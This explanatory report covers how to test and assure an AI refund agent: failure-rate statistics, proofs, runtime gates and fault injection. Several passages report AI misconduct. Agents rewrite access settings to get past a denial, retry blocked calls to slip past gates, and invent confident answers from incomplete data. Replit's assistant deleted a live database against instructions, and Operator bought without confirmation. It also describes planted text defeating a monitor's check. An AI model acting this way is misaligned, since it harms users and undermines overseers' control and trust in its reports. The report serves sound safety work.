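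Testing only group bookings is enough only if the agent strands no one with other kinds of booking. If it also misreads dates, and this strands someone with an ordinary booking once in 50,000 requests, it already exceeds the limit, and tests on group bookings won't reveal this, however many are run.

Waymo has done something similar by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its own car in them. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This method provides evidence about fatal crashes without waiting for the car to have any, but it covers only the ways in which people crash, and a driverless car may crash in other ways.

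Testers can also use a program to search for inputs that make a model misbehave. The failures it finds may be too rare ever to come up in use, and it may miss others because it searched in the wrong place. A search can therefore show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen.

### Extrapolation from the tail

A test that ends without a failure may still have come close to one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use those near misses to predict failures in a much larger number of queries. Because a model's answers vary, each query has some probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. The method then has three steps:

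1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each test query, by running it many times or by reading the probability of a particular output from the model.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and fit a line that relates the probability to how rare such a query is.
3. Extend the line to queries too rare to appear in the test.

Suppose one query in n has at least a probability p of causing a severe failure. The line is straight only when −ln p and n are both plotted on logarithmic scales, so −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if 1 refund request in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a severe failure, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance, the values of −ln p are 9.2 and 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Continuing the pattern gives 5.2 and then 3.9. The worst request in 10,000 would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of causing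 a severe failure, and the worst in 100,000 about a 2 per cent chance.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86 per cent of cases. Across all settings, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of a line to the worst ten, underestimated the probability 72 per cent of the time.

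A tenfold error would matter a great deal to the airline, whose limits for serious and severe failures differ by a factor of 200. The method is better for warning that trouble is likely at full scale than for proving that a limit holds. It also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge can fail when users adapt their queries to the model. Testers would probably also have to run each risky request thousands of times. Most of the published experiments avoided this by reading a probability directly from the model, but a stranded family is the result of many words and tool calls.

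Over many requests, the chance of at least one failure can also be high even if the chance for each request is low. For n requests, it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that request i fails. If each of 100,000 requests had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a severe failure, the chance of at least one would be about 63 per cent.

### Clean records over repeated attempts

So far each request has been a separate event, but a fraudster can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the value of a clean record then depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. The paper covers tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task, so a clean record here means that the agent never succeeded. The task has four milestones, and the agent attempts each one ten times from a prepared starting point. All 40 attempts fail.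 How many attempts could the agent make once deployed before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 per cent?

At a confidence level of 97.5 per cent, the number of attempts is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed. Each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt.

The calculation starts with the highest success rate that still fits the record. If the agent had the same chance p of success at every milestone, the probability of 40 failures in a row would be (1 − p)⁴⁰, which equals 2.5 per cent when p is about 8.8 per cent. An agent that loses its progress needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of p⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. In B attempts, such a run could end in B − 3 places, so the total chance is at most (B − 3) × p⁴, which stays under 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts. An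 agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts, and the chance of that passes 1 per cent by the eleventh attempt.

A fraud against the refund agent could have the same structure. The fraudster persuades the agent that they are the passenger, changes the email address on the booking, replaces the payment card and then asks for a refund. If each new conversation starts from scratch and the airline reverses unfinished changes, a fraudster who fails at any step has to start again. But if the new email address stays in the booking, they can return the next day and try to replace the card. The airline can therefore make the same test record much stronger evidence of safety by ensuring that no progress carries over from a failed attempt.

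These numbers hold only if no attempt in use has a better chance of succeeding than the tests measured, whatever happened before it. A fraudster who learns from each refusal or finds a route that skips a milestone breaks this condition. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues took their 40 failures from a published test of Google's Gemini 1.0 models. They present the result as conditional on these assumptions, which the test doesn't check.

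### When failure rates can be multiplied

Attempts can also share a hidden cause. Suppose a certain wording fools the agent at every step and a fraudster has a 1 in 10 chance of finding it. Testing two steps, each with a new fraudster, would give a success rate of 1 in 10 at both. Multiplying these rates gives 1 in 100, but a single fraudster's chance of getting through both steps is 1 in 10, because the wording that works at the first also works at the second.

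The same mistake can make a safety check look far better than it is. Suppose the refund agent would cancel the wrong booking once in 10,000 requests, and the software company adds a second AI model that missed one error in ten when it was tested. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 100,000, which is the permitted rate. This is correct only if the second model is as likely to catch the agent's errors as the errors in its test. If ambiguous messages mislead both models, the second might miss half of the agent's errors, and the rate would be 1 in 20,000.

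Software engineers once hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million inputs and they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, and that they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other researchers confirmed the result. Programmers working separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

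AI models may have more in common than those programmers did, especially if the checker is another copy of the agent's model. Kaddour and colleagues used second copies as reviewers, and these were poor at spotting failed work. The experiment didn't measure how often different models make the same error, but it is a good reason not to assume a copy will catch what the original missed. Human reviewers may not be independent either, since people can struggle with the same cases as the AI.

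When failures are rare, testing can't easily establish that two versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would conclude that the system was a thousand times safer than it is. To rule out this error, they would have to measure the joint failure rate directly, which takes as many tests as measuring the failure rate of the whole system.

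If nothing is known about how their failures are related, the chance that two safeguards both fail can be as high as the failure rate of the better one. The manager should therefore test the agent and its checker together, and plant errors the agent has made instead of invented ones. A check that works differently from the model is also less likely to share its mistakes. For example, a few lines of code can compare the reference number on the passenger's ticket with the booking about to be cancelled. An ambiguous complaint can't affect the result, because the code doesn't use the complaint. Where testing can't show that failures are rare enough, an enforced restriction of this kind may be the only practical way to support the limit.

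## Prove or enforce what testing cannot show

The airline would need about 300,000 test requests without a severe failure to show that the refund agent stays within its limit on such failures. A proof could show this without any test requests, as long as its assumptions hold. Its value to the airline depends on whether it covers something the AI model wrote, the ordinary software around the model, or the model's own behaviour.

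### Proofs about outputs, software and models

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. People have to trust only its small core, the kernel, and not whoever wrote the proof, because a wrong step fails the check. This suits AI models well, and by late 2026 they can write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. They can also write a program together with a proof that it meets a specification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the mathematician and engineer David Dalrymple notes that such a check would be much harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests, because the proof has to hold in all cases. The software company could use this method for the code that sends payments, but not for the agent's decisions on complaints, which have no formal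 specification.

Proofs about conventional software have a longer record. A well-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, put seL4 and other verified components into real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that they held up under sustained attack by testers. Proofs have been impractical for large systems, though Ammann expects AI to change that. A payment service's set of rules is small enough for the airline to use proofs now.

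Much less can be proved about the AI model itself. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Assuming exact arithmetic doesn't help, because computers round numbers and the proof may not apply to the model as it actually runs.

Researchers have had some success with small networks. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, in which software turned a network trained to add numbers into Python code that his team then proved correct for any numbers. For networks that control machines, Ammann favours certificates, which are mathematical objects whose existence implies, for example, that a power grid stays stable. Certificates are hard to find but easy to check. Neither method comes close to proving that a language model will read a fare rule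 correctly. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young adds that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Engineers can sometimes avoid these worst cases by designing systems to be verifiable.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to get guarantees even if nobody understands the inside of the model. It has three components:

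- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings and how uncertain that description is;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Each component can be weak or strong. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to models that experts have fully audited or derived from physics. Verifiers range from ad hoc testing, through automated searches for failures, to a sound upper bound on the failure rate and a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues count only the top three of their eleven levels of verifier as strong. They also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and any simplifications in it to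 be conservative.

For the refund agent, the specification could be that the airline never refunds the same ticket twice. The world model would describe the ticket records and the payment service. It could allow any message from a passenger and any proposal from the language model, so it wouldn't have to predict either. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way, since an accurate model of a person would be too complex to audit. The verifier would then prove that the payment software rejects a second refund whatever the agent requests.

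### Wrong world models and incomplete specifications

Suppose the world model assumes that every successful payment returns a confirmation. Software that treats an unconfirmed payment as a failed one would then pass the proof, but the airline would still pay twice when the payment service slows down. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that it matches reality, and would prefer to list the threats directly and argue why each would or wouldn't occur. The objection is stronger for more ambitious proofs. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed requiring proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds thinks would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

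Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a refund request takes ten steps and ε is 1 in a million. The chance of a violation is then at most about 1 in 100,000 per request, which is the airline's limit for severe failures. But to confirm that value of ε by testing alone, the company would need about 3 million steps without an error, or 300,000 requests. The proof reduces the testing needed only if the company has some other reason to trust the world model, such as a payment provider's complete list of the responses its service can return.

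They also reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This seems right, because a reviewer who reads "every successful payment returns a confirmation" can dispute it, but might not notice the same assumption in a set of tests. Third, they reply that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because one successful plan is enough to do harm, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan.

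The specification can be wrong even when the world model is right. An agent that refused every refund would satisfy a rule against paying the same refund twice. The airline can add a rule against wrongful refusals, but it can add rules only for harms that someone has thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is hard to define, and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking it once a system optimises for the substitute. They answer that most other approaches also have to specify what the system should do. AI could help by drafting specifications and finding cases where two drafts conflict. Some narrow properties are worth proving now, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials.

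A proof can also be about the wrong system. Ammann points out that an outsider needs good reason to believe that the proof describes the system in question. The airline should check that it covers the release and settings it is running. Even a proof about the right release may leave out physical properties of the hardware, which attackers have exploited to break into verified systems.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

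The UK has put £59 million into the idea through ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple founded. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems, because general models were gaining the necessary abilities faster than it had expected. It moved the £18 million to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. By May 2026, Ammann, the new director, thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Eight cybersecurity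 projects are sharing £22 million instead. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

None of this settles whether guaranteed safe AI can work in the settings it was first proposed for. A buyer like the airline is more likely to get cheaper proofs about the software that surrounds an agent.

### Checks outside the model

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the engineering principle that people should understand critical components almost completely. They consider this infeasible for AI, so they recommend surrounding the AI with simpler guards and trusting it as little as possible. Runtime enforcement follows this approach, and the simplest guards are permissions. If an agent has no tool for changing a payment card, no message can make it change one.

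Spending caps limit the size of a loss but not its likelihood. The airline's €500 cap on each refund wouldn't stop the agent from sending a thousand refunds of €499, so the airline also needs a cap on the daily total. The payment software has to enforce both caps, because a cap that exists only in the agent's instructions depends on the agent following it.

Rule checkers examine each action before it takes effect. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes several designs. In AgentSpec, a rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule for the refund agent could trigger on a call to the payment tool, check whether an earlier payment for the same ticket is still unconfirmed, and if so block the call and alert staff. GuardAgent uses a second agent to write and run code that checks the first agent's actions, and ShieldAgent turns policy documents into probabilistic rules.

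Some rules depend on what happened earlier. A shield follows the sequence of events and blocks the next action if it would break a rule. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. One for the refund agent would be:

□ ∀b (cancel(b) → ◆ confirmed(b))

This means that at all times, for every booking b, the agent may cancel b only if the passenger has already confirmed it.

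The checker can crash or lose its connection to the database. When this happens, the rule gates that Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested in *Reason Less, Verify More* let the action through, to avoid blocking legitimate requests. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) sends the action for review instead. The airline should do the same, or deny the action. If the booking database is unreachable 1 per cent of the time, a gate that lets unchecked actions through will miss at least 1 harmful action in 100, and tests with a working database won't show this.

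### How often checks miss or wrongly block actions

Generic rules have done badly at both catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs of GPT-4o, an older model, through a monitor with five general rules, such as one requiring approval before any payment. The monitor missed 30 per cent of the successful attacks and raised an alarm on 29 per cent of harmless runs. On banking tasks it missed under 3 per cent of attacks but raised an alarm on 79 per cent of harmless runs. The false alarms arose mainly because the records contained no approvals, so the monitor had to flag every action of a risky type.

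More specific rules did better when the records included the necessary facts, but attackers could plant those facts. One simple check looked at where a payee's details came from. Adding a single line of text defeated it in 94 to 99 per cent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the details to the lookup that produced them fixed this without adding false alarms. The refund gate should likewise take the card number from the booking record, not from the conversation.

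Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, compared a language model that reads the whole conversation with code that sees only the proposed action. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and looked at actions that would change a record:

| Agent's model | Language-model checker: violations missed / share of all changes blocked | Code checker: violations missed / share of all changes blocked |
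|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 14 / 44 per cent | 3 of 15 / 74 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 4 / 37 per cent | 1 of 3 / 79 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 19 / 58 per cent | 11 of 16 / 71 per cent |

The "violations" are all changes that agents attempted on tasks where they should have refused, so the labels are approximate. The blocked shares include justified blocks, for instance when an agent hadn't yet asked the customer to confirm. The language-model checker told agents what was missing, and they completed at least as many of the tasks that required a change as they did without a checker. With the code checker, Claude completed 5 of these 26 tasks on all four attempts, down from 13.

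The code checker's disadvantage is partly unavoidable. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups. The same cancellation can be right if the passenger has confirmed it and wrong otherwise, so a checker that is given only the cancellation must get one of the two cases wrong.

Code works well for rules that depend only on stored facts. Using the same airline tasks, Reddy and colleagues found that a gate that checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation was right all 161 times it blocked an action. A gate for baggage changes was right in only 2 of 42 blocks. These figures don't show how many violations the gates missed. Four gates together raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 30 to 42 per cent, because 78 per cent of its failures left the database wrong without any error message. A smaller test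 with GPT-5.2 suggested a similar gain.

The gain didn't extend to retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden actions. The gates in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* also had no significant effect on τ²-bench. A gate can also consistently apply the wrong rule, so *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends having other people write test scenarios and deliberately altering rules to see whether the tests detect the changes.

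A single accuracy figure does not separate missed harmful actions from false alarms. Yang reports that AgentTrust gave the right verdict in 95 per cent of 300 scenarios. If half of those scenarios were harmful and every error was a miss, it would have missed 10 per cent of the harmful actions. Small samples also leave the miss rate uncertain. Even with the result of 0 misses in 14, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 19 per cent.

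### The two-stage calculation

An imperfect gate can still make the limit on severe failures testable. Call it a severe attempt when the agent tries to do something that would cause a severe failure if nothing stopped it. If every such action has to pass through the gate, then

severe failure rate = rate of severe attempts × share of severe attempts that the gate misses

The software company first runs the agent on 1,497 requests and sees no severe attempt. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on the rate of severe attempts is 1 in 500. The company then tests the gate on 598 severe attempts, and the gate blocks them all, so the upper limit on its miss rate is 1 in 200. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 100,000, the rate the airline permits.

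Each limit has up to a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low is no more than 10 per cent, and the company can be 90 per cent confident in the result. Testing the whole system directly would take about 230,000 clean requests for the same confidence, instead of 2,095 tests. For 95 per cent confidence, the two stages need 1,843 and 736 tests, while direct testing needs 299,572 clean requests.

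The second factor in the multiplication is the gate's miss rate on the agent's own severe attempts, so the calculation doesn't assume that the agent and the gate fail independently. The 598 tests must therefore resemble the attempts this agent would make in use. Such attempts are hard to obtain, since the agent made none in 1,497 requests. The company could give the agent unusually confusing requests, collect attempts from earlier releases, or plant errors by hand, but each of these methods makes the sample less like real use.

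Suppose the gate is the code that compares the ticket's reference number with the booking. It would block all 598 attempts to cancel somebody else's booking. But it would allow an attempt to cancel the return flight of a passenger who is already abroad, because the reference matches. If 1 in 10 real attempts is of that kind, the severe failure rate could be as high as 1 in 5,000, twenty times the limit. A proof that the gate never accepts a mismatched reference could replace the tests for mismatches, but it wouldn't prevent the return flight cancellations.

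Retries can also invalidate the calculation. Kang and colleagues found that agents often changed a blocked call and tried again. If each of four attempts has an independent 1 in 200 chance of getting past the gate, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 in 50, and the severe failure rate rises to about 1 in 25,000. The company should either end the agent's access after the first block or count a request as a miss if any attempt gets through.

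The tests must include legitimate requests too, because a gate that blocked every cancellation would pass all 598. Wrongly sending 5 per cent of the airline's 10,000 monthly requests to staff, at $5 each, would cost $2,500 a month. At the 29 per cent false-alarm rate that Kekatos and colleagues measured, it would cost about $14,500.

Finally, the agent must have no way around the gate. If it can also cancel a flight through the tool for changing bookings, and wrongly does so in 1 request in 50,000, those errors alone amount to twice the permitted rate. The airline can close that route by giving the booking system's credentials only to the gate and checking that no other tool has them. This doesn't close every route, because Kang and colleagues' checker, like most gates, examines only tool calls. An agent that wrongly tells a family their flight home is cancelled may strand them without calling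 any tool, so its messages to passengers need a separate check.

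## Break it on purpose and record how it fails

The software company ran its 1,000 test requests with every tool working, so the tests couldn't show what the refund agent does when the payment service accepts a refund but the confirmation never arrives. When that happened, the agent paid a passenger twice. To find such failures before they affect passengers, engineers cause the fault deliberately and record how the system behaves. They have long used this method, called fault injection, on computer hardware, and have more recently applied it to live internet services.

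### How to inject a fault

The tester puts a small program between the agent and its tools. The program passes most calls through unchanged, but at a chosen moment it returns an error, delays the tool's answer or changes it.

The airline's own record of outages is the best guide to which faults to inject. For faults it hasn't met yet, it can look at failures other people have reported. For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. An AI model sorted the threads and found about 14,800 failures. Seventy per cent were explicit error messages. Most of the rest were wrong or malformed results, or answers that came late or never.

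The tester then decides how long each fault lasts. Trying again is the right response to a brief timeout but useless if the agent has permanently lost its access. Trying a payment again can also make it go through twice. In Iannillo and colleagues' tests, an injected error message came back without the request reaching the tool, so a second attempt did no harm. The airline also needs a test in which the payment goes through and only the confirmation is lost.

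A longer fault also affects more passengers. The airline receives about 14 requests an hour. If confirmations went missing for four hours and every request led to a second payment, the airline would make about 56 duplicate payments. At $200 each, they would cost about $11,200, which is more than its monthly error budget of $10,000.

The tester runs the same request with and without the fault to see what difference it makes. This takes more than one fault-free run, because agents vary from run to run. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks. Two fault-free runs of the same task left the databases and files in the same state only 63 per cent of the time. After a timeout, the result matched a fault-free run 60 per cent of the time, so the timeout had made little difference. A tester with only one fault-free run might have blamed the timeout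 for all the mismatches.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, measure the damage only on tasks the system can normally do:

loss = faulted runs that fail although the matching clean run succeeded / all faulted runs whose matching clean run succeeded

An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task would show a loss of 10 per cent even if the fault had no effect. The tester should therefore also calculate the loss between pairs of clean runs and compare the two figures.

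Testers also need to check that the fault occurred. Iannillo and colleagues set up 450 runs with faults, but in 55 of them no fault occurred. In 29 of those 55, this was because the agent never called a tool. Counting such runs makes the faults look less damaging than they are.

Finally, the tester sorts the runs by outcome. For the lost confirmation, the outcomes might be:

| Outcome | What the refund agent does |
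|---|---|
| Unaffected | Looks up the payment, finds that it went through and tells the passenger |
| Reduced quality | Resolves the request correctly, but keeps the passenger waiting for an hour |
| Clean stop | Pays nothing more, says it can't confirm the refund and passes the case to staff |
| Silent error | Tells the passenger that the refund failed, without having checked |
| Harmful action | Sends the money again |

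These categories should depend on records, such as payments and messages, not on a judge's impression of the agent's behaviour. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), two AI judges sorted runs into types of behaviour, such as drifting from the task or repeating a failed call. They agreed on 67 per cent of the runs, compared with 94 per cent when they instead checked final answers against the known truth.

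A clean stop also needs its own category because ordinary scoring can give it a low score. One agent in Iannillo and colleagues' tests reported that its map search wasn't working, offered to try another approach, and scored 0 on every measure. Another did unit conversions from memory instead of using the required tool, and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

### Error messages and plausible wrong data

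Agents notice faults much more often when an error message accompanies them. Kraishan injected one fault per run, and agents treated the result as a problem in 91 per cent of runs with an explicit error. The rate was 59 per cent when the tool instead returned a believable but wrong value, such as a number 20 to 60 per cent off. Some of that 59 per cent may be false alarms, because agents also reported problems in 27 per cent of runs where nothing had gone wrong.

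Kaynar and colleagues ran four agents 2,100 times with nine types of fault and looked at what the agents then told the user. In one case a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. With incomplete data of this kind, 38 per cent of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. When the system refused access, only 15 per cent did, and 78 per cent ended with the agent admitting failure or giving no result.

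The difference seems to come from the data itself. A further experiment changed only what the tool returned. Incomplete data led to invented answers in 35 per cent of runs and refusals in 16 per cent. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar gap with five other agents. Their average scores ranged from 8.6 to 10 out of 10 when tools failed to run properly, but from 4.2 to 5.2 when tools returned bad data.

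Telling agents to be careful doesn't close this gap. Kraishan added an instruction to check every result, but detection didn't improve. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never to invent a value. This reduced invented answers from 17 to 14 per cent overall, but didn't reduce them when data was incomplete, presumably because an agent can't report a problem it hasn't noticed.

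The evidence is less clear on whether reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, invented answers rose from 17 to 26 per cent. Yet the reasoning models Kraishan tested reported problems about 9 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. Kraishan could count only what the agents wrote, so both results could be right if reasoning models sometimes notice a problem without mentioning it.

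Most of the models in these experiments are smaller or older than the best available, so a newer agent may do better. But in Kaynar and colleagues' tests, even the model that invented answers least often, DeepSeek-V4, did so in 27 per cent of runs with incomplete data.

For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a booking lookup that returns only two of a family's three tickets. The agent refunds those two and tells the family that the refund is complete. No tool has reported an error, so the airline's technical monitoring shows nothing unusual. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that the same fault can lead to the same outcome whether or not the agent had a chance to discover it. If a later lookup showed all three tickets, the agent overlooked the evidence, but if no tool ever showed the third, the software company has to repair the lookup.

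### How much performance drops

Iannillo and colleagues used their collection of failures to build a realistic mix of faults. They tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and the six times larger gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks. They ran each combination of model, framework and task three times in each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs: without the fault-injection program, with it present but inactive, and with it injecting faults.

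With faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Between 88 and 97 per cent of the runs with faults still finished, depending on the model and framework, so anyone who measured only whether runs finished would have missed most of the drop in performance.

With faults introduced, the larger model kept about the same share of its normal score as the smaller one, although the margin of error was wide enough to allow a modest difference in either direction. Both models also come from the same family, so the result doesn't show that size never helps. It is a reason to test a larger model before paying extra for its resilience.

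Iannillo and colleagues call the experiment a stress test because the 60 per cent drop doesn't predict what happens in ordinary use. Lasting faults made up 91 per cent of the mix, and people report such faults more often than glitches that disappear on their own.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that most of its models scored close to the maximum for tolerance of broken tools. This seems to contradict these results, but it tested different models, some of them much stronger, and its scoring was less sensitive. It compared success rates with and without faults, so a fault that made the work worse without making the result wrong didn't count. Iannillo and colleagues instead had an AI judge grade the quality of the work.

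How long the faults lasted probably mattered too. At the Princeton team's failure probability of 20 per cent, if calls fail independently, a second attempt works four times in five, and three attempts in a row all fail less than 1 per cent of the time. In Iannillo and colleagues' tests, nearly all the injected faults persisted and affected every tool, so an agent that tried again or switched tools usually met the same fault.

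Other experiments also suggest that agents cope fairly well with short faults. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected timeouts, rate limits and incomplete responses, many of which a retry could overcome. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults. An agent that also reflected on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52, though with so few faults the difference could be due to chance. The benchmark had only 20 tasks, and the two models it tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are old.

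In Kraishan's tests, where each fault occurred once, only the loss of a tool clearly changed the final state, which then matched that of a fault-free run 40 per cent of the time instead of 63 per cent. Wrong data had no clear effect, but this measure doesn't cover what the agent told the user. An agent that changed nothing in the database but misinformed the passenger would count as having recovered.

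### Faults between cooperating agents

The software company may have built the refund agent as a team, with one agent to read the message, another to work out the refund and a third to approve it. Faults can then occur in the messages between them. Zhou and colleagues injected such faults in a study of more than 29,000 runs. Among failures with complete records, 21 per cent gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The figure rose to 76 per cent when part of a message was missing, because the next agent accepted what had arrived.

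About 3 per cent of runs with faults succeeded when the agents worked in a chain or under a supervisor, compared with 53 per cent when the agent that gathered the evidence also sent it directly to the agent that made the decision. The direct copy didn't pass through the fault, so the result shows the value of a second, undamaged copy. A second copy wouldn't help if the same fault affected both. In matched comparisons, switching to this arrangement rescued 19 to 27 per cent of failed runs, while switching models rescued fewer than 5 per cent.

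Delays can also spread through a team. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, delayed one model call by one second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. The whole job took 48 seconds longer on average and about 14 seconds longer at the median. A few very slow runs raised the average, and some of the extra time may be ordinary variation between runs.

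### When the tools work and the agent breaks down

An agent can also fail when every tool works. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so in a long case the scaffold may drop or summarise the earlier parts. If a passenger writes at the start that the return flight must not change, and the summary leaves this out, the agent may cancel that flight. Instructions can conflict, for instance when the airline wants a case closed today but its rules require a document the passenger can't get until next week. Or a rule may block the goal, as when the original card has expired.

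Some agents respond to an obstacle by removing it. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, agents were denied access to a file they needed. When the researchers let them change the access settings, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 10 to 82 per cent. The researchers had permitted this and counted it as recovery, but an airline should be alarmed if its refund agent changed access settings without permission, even if the passenger received the right amount.

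Hägele, Gema and colleagues asked a more general question in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026): when models fail, do they pursue the wrong goal consistently or behave erratically? They mostly ran each question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the refund agent should refuse a request but pays it with probability q. If paying counts as 1 and refusing as 0, the average squared error is q, the squared bias is q² and the variance is q(1 − q). The error-incoherence is therefore 1 − q. An agent that pays every time scores 0, and one that pays once in ten attempts scores 0.9.

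Across science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex work are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

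RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this measure isn't what people normally mean by incoherence. A system that makes very few errors, all of them random, counts as highly incoherent but could still pursue a goal very effectively. The formula supports this objection, because if the refund agent improves so that its chance of wrongly paying falls from 50 to 10 per cent, its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. In the comments, the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications. They maintained that greater intelligence doesn't reliably make errors more coherent, and that the effect of task length is robust.

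*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the effect of length. A long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the effect comes from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that a single measure can combine failures with different causes and remedies.

These experiments measured errors on questions and tasks with defined targets. They didn't test whether an agent would break a rule to reach its goal, so they don't settle how the refund agent would behave when a rule blocks a refund. But the airline can borrow the method by running the same blocked request 30 times. If the agent takes the same forbidden route in most runs, it has a consistent fault that a fraudster could exploit. It could be misreading the rule or putting the task ahead of the rules, and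 rewording the rule would help to tell which. If the agent does something different each time, 30 runs may not include the worst thing it can do.

### Incidents in real use

In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database, although it had been told not to. The same year, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user confirmation it was supposed to get. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites both as examples of agents that seemed capable in internal assessments but then failed in use.

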